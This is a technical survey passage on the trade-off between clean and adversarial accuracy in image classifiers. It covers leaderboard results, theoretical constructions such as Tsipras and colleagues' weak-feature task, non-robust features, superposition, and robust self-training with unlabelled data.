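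A copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 has no entry dated later than 2024. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no change to the project's code between 31 March and 31 August 2025. Newer entries are missing more because the leaderboard has been quiet than because progress has been lacking. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, both higher than the top leaderboard entry. Its model is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate.

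One robust CIFAR-100 model has 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% robust accuracy. On clean images, it is more accurate than a standard WideResNet-28-10 but 13.6 percentage points less accurate than the best standard model, so whether it gives up clean accuracy depends on which of the two it replaces.

### Why one method can show the opposite pattern

Raising the weight on robustness within a single method usually lowers clean accuracy, as it did in the TRADES experiments with ten different weights. The CIFAR-100 list on RobustBench, for example, includes two WideResNet-34-10 models trained with Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training, one at a robustness weight of 0 and the other at 6. (The method trains on attacked pictures even at 0.) The model trained at 6 has 2.2 points more robust accuracy and 9.6 points less clean accuracy. The first row below shows this pair, and the others show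 what happened when researchers changed something else. ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2 are the smaller and larger of Wu, Song and colleagues' transformers.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness weight from 0 to 6 (CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10) | 70.25% → 60.64% | 27.16% → 29.33% |
| Robustness weight from 2 to 6 (CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2) | 95.21% → 93.07% | 71.22% → 70.69% |
| Extra training pictures (CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16) | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |
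| Larger network (CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2) | 94.35% → 94.75% | 71.31% → 72.17% |
| Three times as much training (CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2) | 94.35% → 94.92% | 71.31% → 72.52% |

More data, a larger network and longer training each raised both clean and robust accuracy. For a given combination of these, changing the robustness weight moves a model along a curve of possible clean and robust accuracies. A better combination moves the whole curve. The leaderboard collects points from many curves, so the two accuracies can rise together across it even if every curve slopes downwards. Clean accuracy can therefore keep rising from year to year, even though raising the robustness weight within one method still lowers it.

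The trade-off also appears between similar models. Two WideResNet-28-10 models from 2023 were both trained on millions of synthetic images. One has 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy, while the other has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy.

The second row of the table is an exception to the usual pattern within one method. Wu, Song and colleagues tried five weights, and robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with a weight of 3. Higher weights lowered clean accuracy further without improving robustness. The weight of 6 that earlier work often used, for example, lost two points of clean accuracy. The changes in robust accuracy are all under a point, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the loss of clean accuracy is clear.

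Changing a network's design can also raise or lower both accuracies together when the data and training method stay the same. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, adversarially trained 6,466 small networks on CIFAR-10, three times each, with the same attack and number of epochs. The networks' rankings by clean accuracy and by accuracy under PGD had a Spearman correlation of 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement arises because robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and some probably comes from very weak designs, including some with most of their connections removed, which do badly on both.

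The best network designs still show a small trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Wu, Liu and colleagues ran a search program 100 times for the network with the highest clean accuracy and another 100 times for the one with the highest accuracy under PGD. The networks found by searching for clean accuracy averaged 79.6% clean and 47.8% robust accuracy, while those found by searching for robust accuracy averaged 79.4% and 48.1%.

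## Whether the data themselves force a trade-off

The data themselves force a trade-off if no classifier can achieve both the lowest possible clean error and the lowest possible robust error. Unlimited training data and computing power would not remove such a trade-off. Theorists have constructed some tasks that have one and others that provably do not, and they disagree about which kind classifying photographs resembles.

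### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed the best-known example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but averaging the weak features cancels most of their noise. The average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

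An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from ηy to −ηy, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%, although each weak feature has moved by only 6% of its standard deviation. The same budget can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

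Combining the two kinds of feature more cleverly does not avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for any ε of at least 2η, every classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

The proof uses the fact that the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. An attacked input with a correct strong feature therefore looks like a clean input from the other class with a wrong strong feature. Let u be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is correct, and v its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then:

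clean error = p·u + (1 − p)·v

accuracy under this attack = p·v + (1 − p)·u

The classifier gets an attacked input right only if it would get the matching clean input wrong. If its clean error is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is highest when all its clean errors fall on inputs with a wrong strong feature. In that case u = 0 and v = δ/(1 − p), so its accuracy under attack is at most pδ/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ.

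| Clean accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the limit in the last row. No classifier can exceed 95% on both measures, even one designed with full knowledge of how the data are generated.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, leads to the fragile solution when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Minimising its clean loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% accuracy under attack. Minimising its adversarial loss instead sets the weights on the weak features to zero, and both accuracies then equal p.

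The conflict depends on the size of the budget. If ε is smaller than η, the average of the weak features still tends to have the correct sign after the attack. With ε = 0.015 in the example, the averaging classifier keeps 93.3% accuracy under this attack. With 40,000 weak features instead of 10,000, it keeps 99.87%, and the conflict nearly disappears.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier used even pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one used only strongly correlated pixels. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as in the artificial task.

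A deep network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the adversarial training budget grew, from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. A larger budget may make more features unusable, as in the theory. But it also makes the training problem harder, so these figures alone can't show how much each effect contributed to the drop.

### Why the width of the stripes matters

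The alternating stripes that Zhang and colleagues constructed also force a trade-off, even though the labels contain no noise. Each stripe is exactly as wide as the budget ε, so an attacker can move almost any input into a stripe of the other class. Whether the trade-off arises depends on the width of the stripes.

If the stripes have a width w of at least 2ε, the classifier that follows them fails under attack only on inputs within ε of a boundary, which make up about 2ε/w of all inputs. The classifier that always answers "positive" has an error rate of 50% at any width.

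| Width of stripes | Robust error, following the stripes | Robust error, always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 100% | 50% |
| 2ε | 100% | 50% |
| 4ε | 50% | 50% |
| 10ε | 20% | 50% |

If the stripes are at least 4ε wide, no classifier has a lower robust error than the one that follows them. Each point x less than 2ε to the left of a boundary can be paired with the point x + 2ε, which lies across the boundary and has a different label. An attacker can move both points to x + ε, where the classifier gives a single answer, so it fails on at least one of them. Any classifier therefore has robust errors on a length of at least 2ε per boundary, and the one that follows the stripes has them on exactly 2ε.

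With stripes 10ε wide, every classifier has a robust error of at least 20%, but there is no trade-off because the same classifier is best on both measures. A high minimum robust error shows that a task is hard to solve robustly, but it doesn't show that robustness conflicts with clean accuracy. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) extends the idea of pairing points to general two-class problems. Under suitable assumptions, the lowest possible adversarial risk depends on an optimal transport cost, which measures how hard it is to move one class's data onto the other's.

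### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Tsipras and colleagues' example matters for photographs only if photographs contain something like its weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

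E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst change to each picture:

E[min_{δ∈Δ} y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training does not penalize such features, since they lower the clean loss as well as any others.

To test whether non-robust features alone can support accurate classification, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every picture seems to have the wrong label:

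1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the picture slightly so that a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

One version assigned target classes at random, and the other used a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a "cat". The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

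| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The version with a fixed rule is the stricter test, because a network that learned only the visible shapes would label every dog in the test set as a cat and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the perturbations. In the random version, some of the accuracy may come from slight changes to robust features, though Goh measured this leakage and found it small.

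Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. To make each picture, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a chosen training picture. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy both on clean pictures and under attack. When they built the set using a standard network instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

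These experiments show that fragile patterns carry real information about the class, but not that a robust classifier must be less accurate. That would be true only if the fragile patterns corrected mistakes that remain after a classifier has made full use of the robust ones, which neither experiment measured. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

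Some adversarial examples do not depend on useful patterns. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network without transferring to others, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. Removing such a bug need not reduce clean accuracy, because the bug carries no information about the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all.

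### Fragile data or crowded networks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial vulnerability to the network rather than the data. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that partly overlap. This normally works because only a few features are active at a time, so they interfere little, but an attacker can activate many at once. If a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 30 others, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the target, but raising all 30 adds 0.3.

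Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the standard network as in the robust one.

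Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, pictures perturbed with PGD activated an average of 351 of these features, and clean pictures activated 126.

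This account offers another explanation of why a new network trained on the mislabelled pictures can recognise real cats. A perturbation towards "cat" may activate a mixture of genuine features that interfere with the original network's representation of cats, and the new network could learn those features from the perturbed pictures.

The superposition explanation also implies a different kind of trade-off. Superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, so giving it up for robustness would reduce the number of features the network can use. The loss in accuracy would then depend on the network's capacity, whereas the limit in Tsipras and colleagues' task applies to classifiers of any size.

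The evidence for superposition is strongest in the small networks, where Gorton and Lewis could control how much superposition occurred. They could not control it in ResNet-18 or estimate how much of that network's vulnerability it explains. The autoencoder results also fit Ilyas and colleagues' account. A network that has learned to ignore fragile patterns has fewer features to represent, so it would show less superposition even if overlap had not made those patterns fragile.

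### Whether photographs lie far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classification involves no inherent trade-off. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of a different class. The table shows the smallest distance in each dataset.

| Dataset | Between training pictures | From test to training pictures | Budget |
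|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures exclude a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy ones, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't move two images of different classes to the same point.

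Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated if every possible input of one class is at least 2r from every possible input of another. They proved that a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy then exists for any budget up to r. Let Dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest distance. For an input x of class y:

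1. D_y(x) = 0, and Dⱼ(x) is at least 2r for every other class j.
2. Moving x by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, by the triangle inequality.
3. D_y is therefore still below r and every other distance is still above r, so the prediction stays correct.

If the CIFAR-10 measurements held for all possible pictures of its ten classes, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

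The proof is sound, but the measurements cover only a sample of pictures, and points in high-dimensional space tend to lie far apart whatever their labels. The ℓ∞ distance between two CIFAR pictures is the largest difference among 3,072 values, so they are at least 0.2 apart if even one value differs by 0.2. If 50,000 pictures of this size were filled with random noise and labeled by coin toss, the closest two would typically be about 0.9 apart, more than four times the distance measured for CIFAR-10, yet no classifier could label new noise pictures better than chance.

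Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, the closest two inputs would typically be more than 4 apart, compared with a budget of 0.06. A classifier that memorised the sample could have perfect clean and robust accuracy on it, but no classifier can exceed 95% on both for new inputs. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this task are not r-separated, because the strong feature is noisy and the normal distributions overlap. This is true of the distribution, but measuring distances in a sample wouldn't reveal it. The trade-off depends on how the budget compares with the difference between the class means, which is 2η for each weak feature, not on the distance between individual inputs.

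Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, but they argue that very similar pictures of different classes must be rare, since the test sets contain only the few exceptions. This makes it unlikely that many CIFAR-10 pictures are within reach of a differently labelled one, as happens in the narrow stripes, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off that comes from many weak features.

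Even if the classes are truly separated, the proof does not provide a way to find the classifier. It uses the distance to every possible picture of a dog, which requires already knowing what counts as a dog. Using only the training pictures instead gives nearest-neighbour classification, which may fail on new pictures. This is because a test picture may be 0.22 from the nearest training picture of another class but even further from the nearest training picture of its own class.

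Their training experiments give more direct evidence that current methods fall short of what is possible. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of perturbed training pictures correctly, but only 43.5% of perturbed test pictures. Its clean test accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% for a standard network. The network could fit both clean and perturbed training pictures but was less accurate on new ones, which suggests that limited data is part of the cause.

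Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. When added to TRADES with a weight of 6, it raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.7%. So some of the lost robustness was avoidable, but most of the gap in clean accuracy remained.

### When a perturbation changes the right label

In all these results, the classifier must give every perturbed input its original label, even where the perturbation changes the true class. The narrow stripes force a trade-off only because of this requirement.

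*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proposes a definition that avoids this by comparing the model with a reference classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if it changes the model's prediction but not the reference's. If the reference classifies by the true stripes, a model that does the same makes no adversarial errors, so the trade-off disappears.

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the choice of reference. A person who could see only the strong feature would assign the same class before and after the attack, so with that person as the reference, the trade-off would remain. The most accurate classifier also uses the weak features, and the attack usually changes its prediction. If that classifier is the reference, it makes no adversarial errors by definition, so there is no trade-off. Under this definition, accuracy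 and robustness can conflict only where the most accurate classifier and the reference respond differently to a perturbation.

For photographs, human judgment is the natural reference for the correct class, and the two definitions differ only on pictures where a permitted change can alter that class. Tsipras and colleagues judged that this could happen on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 32/255, four times the usual 8/255. Only tests with people can show how often it happens at the usual budget. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* notes that no definition is universally accepted, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

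### Two theorems from October 2026

Two recent papers study the case of unlimited data and count the original label as correct after perturbation. One proves that robustness can reduce clean accuracy at any positive perturbation budget, and the other proves a limit on how far a robust classifier's decision boundary can move.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied models that receive labelled examples of a new task as part of their input and classify a further input without changing their parameters. In each task, the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The main assumptions are:

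- The attacker has an ℓ2 budget smaller than the distance from either class mean to the midpoint between them.
- The model has enough layers to represent the best classifier.
- Training uses a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss.

Kumano proved that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount if the features that separate the classes have different variances, even with infinitely many training tasks and examples. If those features all have the same variance, clean accuracy does not drop.

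The trade-off comes from how the best classifiers weight the features, and it doesn't depend on the type of model. For independent features with means ±μᵢ and variances λᵢ, the most accurate classifier gives each feature a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ. The most robust classifier uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the size of the allowed perturbation. A feature with a small mean and a very small variance is useful on clean data, but an attacker can cancel it with a small perturbation, so the robust classifier gives it less weight. If all the variances are equal, τ scales every weight by the same factor and both classifiers make the same predictions.

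Suppose the data have two features, one with mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the other with mean ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The most accurate classifier weights the second feature 20 times as heavily as the first and has a clean accuracy of 98.73%. At a budget of 0.2, the most robust classifier weights the second feature only about twice as heavily as the first. The table compares the two classifiers at three budgets.

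| ℓ2 budget | Most accurate classifier, under attack | Most robust classifier, clean | Most robust classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.3% | 98.68% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 98.33% | 92.1% |
| 0.2 | 67.2% | 91.79% | 82.5% |

Clean accuracy drops at every budget, by only 0.05 points at the smallest and about 7 points at the largest. Proving that a trade-off exists therefore gives little information about its size.

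Kumano also trained six-layer transformers to separate pairs of image classes they had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference within the variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These experiments used limited data, so they can't show how much of the drop in clean accuracy is forced by the data distribution.

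Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the most robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which always chooses the more likely class and so has the lowest possible clean error. They allowed classifiers of any shape and showed that, within any bounded part of the input space, the distance between the two classifiers' regions for a class is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth.

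The theorem requires that at least one class has data everywhere and that both classes' densities vary continuously. The difference between the two densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. These conditions exclude the stripes, where the more likely class changes abruptly, and separated classes, which have empty space between them. The example with two normally distributed features meets the conditions.

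A small shift in a smooth boundary reduces clean accuracy very little, because the two classes are almost equally likely there. If the boundary moves a distance s, the affected strip is s wide, and the difference between the class densities within it is also roughly proportional to s. The added clean error is therefore roughly proportional to s², so halving a small shift cuts the added error to about a quarter.

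Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as a conflict among linear classifiers, but that theorem covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' task takes only two values, so the task lacks the continuous densities that the new theorem requires. The constants in the new theorem depend on the data and may be large. For smooth boundaries, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR picture. A perturbation budget that is small for each pixel may therefore allow a large shift.

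Morris and colleagues extended their result to finite training sets, but their guarantee needs up to about ε^(−3d) examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the perturbation limit. For CIFAR images and a limit of 8/255, that number has more than 13,000 digits, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

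## How limited data and limited models create a trade-off

Even if a task allows high accuracy on both clean and perturbed inputs, too little training data or too simple a model can create a trade-off. Enough data or a good enough model should remove this kind of trade-off.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Their task has two classes, each normally distributed over d features, with means θ and −θ and standard deviation σ in every feature. A typical feature has a mean of about +1 or −1, but σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so a single feature carries little information about the class.

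One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε, about ε²√d examples are enough, where d is the number of features. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning method achieves much better than 50% robust accuracy on average. Both rates omit constant factors. For a fixed ε, a task with 100 times as many features needs roughly ten times as many examples for robust accuracy.

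Suppose there are a million features with means of ±1, with σ = 16 and ε = 0.25. A simple linear classifier weights each feature by its average in the training data, after reversing the sign of examples from the negative class.

| Labelled examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 36% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each learned weight is the feature's true mean plus noise. On clean inputs, the noise in a million weights mostly cancels out. But an attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes that sum larger. With one training example, the average absolute weight is 12.8, so the attack removes 0.25 × 12.8 = 3.2 per feature from a margin that averages 1 per feature. With 20 examples, the average absolute weight is 3.0 and the attack removes 0.74 per feature.

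Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning method. If θ is drawn at random and z is its best estimate from the training data, anyone who knows only those data expects positive inputs to centre on z and negative ones on −z. With few examples, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract z from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, which makes the two classes look the same. The bound contains log d because the attacker must be able to cancel the largest of the d coordinates.

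Real images show a similar pattern. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Schmidt and colleagues found that clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' network did far better on perturbed training images than on perturbed test images, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

In the Gaussian task, a shortage of examples explains low robust accuracy, but not why robust training lowers clean accuracy. The same classifier is ideal for both clean and robust accuracy, and the averaging rule does well on clean inputs even with few examples.

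### How correct extra data can raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that robust training can raise clean error even when a perfect model exists and every perturbed example has the correct label. The paper studied linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results.

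Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the training set has one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with the correct answer 1. This example fixes the third coefficient but gives no information about the other two. Many models fit it, so training requires a rule for choosing among them. The minimum-norm rule picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, here (0, 0, 1).

Now suppose the attacker can add (1, 1, −1) to an input. This does not change the true answer, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Robust training therefore adds the example (1, 1, 0), also with the answer 1. The first two coefficients must add up to 1 to fit this example, and the minimum-norm rule sets both to 0.5.

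If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, clean error is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, each multiplied by the variance of its input. With variances of 1 and 10 for the first two inputs:

- Before the extra example: 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1
- After it: 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75

The extra example halves the error in the first coefficient but creates an error as large as the remaining half in the second, which counts ten times as much. The minimum-norm rule weights the two coefficients equally, even though their variances differ. If the second variance were 3, the clean error would stay at 1, and below 3 it would fall.

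Raghunathan and colleagues proved that added data cannot raise clean error in this setting if any of these conditions holds:

- All inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance.
- The original and added examples together determine every coefficient.
- There is one added example, and it points along a principal direction of the data (an eigenvector of the covariance matrix).

The example breaks all three. Also adding the input (1, 0, 0) with its correct answer would determine every coefficient and bring the error to zero. A milder condition is enough when only one example is added. That example cannot increase the error if the largest variance along any principal direction is at most twice the smallest, and the part of the true coefficients that the original data do not determine lies along one such direction.

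The trade-off can also appear when fitting curves. Raghunathan and colleagues took a few points from a staircase-shaped function that a straight line fits well overall. Adding perturbed copies of the points forces the fitted curve to be flat around each one. The smoothest curve that fits all these points can then have large errors where there are no training points. In one version, the ratio of its clean error to that of the curve fitted without perturbed copies grows at least as fast as the square of the number of stairs.

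If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should disappear with enough data. In CIFAR-10 experiments with a fairly small network, the gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. Deep networks do not literally follow the minimum-norm rule, so the theory shows how a gap can arise but does not prove that this is the cause in practice.

### Robust self-training

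Robust self-training uses unlabelled data to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use that model to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model robustly on both collections.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method keeps robustness from worsening clean performance in linear regression without noise. In their version, the new model must fit the labelled examples exactly and give the same answer before and after any perturbation. Among the models that do both, they choose the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's.

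The proof can be interpreted geometrically. The distance between two models is measured by the average squared difference between their predictions, and a model's clean error is its distance from the true model. The models that meet the demands form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, which contains the true model. Moving from the ordinary model to the nearest point in that set therefore cannot increase the clean error.

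The table applies the method to the three-coefficient example. For the robust error, the attacker may add or subtract up to one copy of (1, 1, −1), and the first input follows a normal distribution.

| Training | Coefficients | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.60 |
| With the perturbed example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

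The unlabelled data show that the second input varies more than the first, so the method avoids errors in the second coefficient. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the true answer.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that almost all the extra data robust learning needs in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task can be unlabelled. Their method trains a rough classifier on the few labelled examples that ordinary learning needs, then uses it to label the rest. Many of those labels are wrong, but averaging over enough examples removes most of the noise. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result, with unlabelled examples replacing labelled ones up to a constant factor in the number needed.

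For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The TRADES rows come from Carmon and colleagues, and the others from Raghunathan and colleagues.

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
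| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | No | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Both accuracies rise, but adversarial training still has lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. The gap is 7.9 points without the unlabelled pictures and 4.6 points with them. The method thus removes less than half of the gap, whereas in the regression theory it removes all of it.

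The labels from the ordinary model are important to the method. When Carmon and colleagues skipped the labelling and only required consistent predictions on the unlabelled pictures, the model reached 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy, about the same as TRADES alone.

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, Raghunathan and colleagues' robust self-training reached 95.15% clean accuracy with a smaller network, compared with 94.63% for ordinary training and 92.69% for adversarial training. Robust self-training used extra images that ordinary training did not, so this comparison does not show that robustness came without a loss of clean accuracy.

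Tests on SVHN show that extra training pictures help almost as much without labels as with them. Carmon and colleagues' robust model, trained on 73,000 labelled pictures, had 94.7% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adding 531,000 unlabelled pictures raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%. Adding the same pictures with their true labels raised them to 97.5% and 86.4%.

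### When more data widens the gap

More training data does not always narrow the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary models. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) found that with weak perturbations, the gap first grows and then shrinks to zero as data increases, but that with perturbations strong enough to change the true answer, the gap persists even with unlimited data. Prach and Lampert add that in Min, Chen and Karbasi's Gaussian tasks, a robust linear classifier's test loss can rise as the training set grows.

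A one-feature example shows how both patterns can arise. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary learner uses the feature in whichever direction the training average points. A robust learner uses it only if the average is larger than ε, because an attacker could otherwise reverse it. The table shows the probability that each learner uses the feature in the right direction, minus the probability of using it in the wrong one.

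| Training examples | Ordinary | Robust, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At the smaller budget, the gap is widest at around 100 examples, when the ordinary learner already relies on the feature but the robust learner sometimes doesn't. At the larger budget, the robust learner uses the feature only when a small sample overestimates its mean. More data corrects the overestimate, so the robust learner stops using the feature and loses whatever clean accuracy it provided.

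A gap that grows with the training set therefore does not show that the trade-off is permanent, because the gap may start to shrink with even more data.

### When the robust pattern is hard to learn

Prach and Lampert proved that robust learning can need exponentially more data than ordinary learning. In their task, all features but one are +1 or −1, and the label depends on their combination in an arbitrary way. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label. An ordinary learner can always predict the label from that sign, but a tiny perturbation can set the last feature to zero. A robust classifier must instead match every combination of the other features to its label, and a learner cannot infer the labels of combinations that are missing from the training set.

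With 23 features, the large ones can combine in about 4.2 million ways. A training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, so on average a robust learner is right at most 50.6% of the time. A perfect robust classifier exists, but learning it takes millions of examples.

Prach and Lampert then looked for similar features in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on only some of the components. They measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

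| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean | Robust network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
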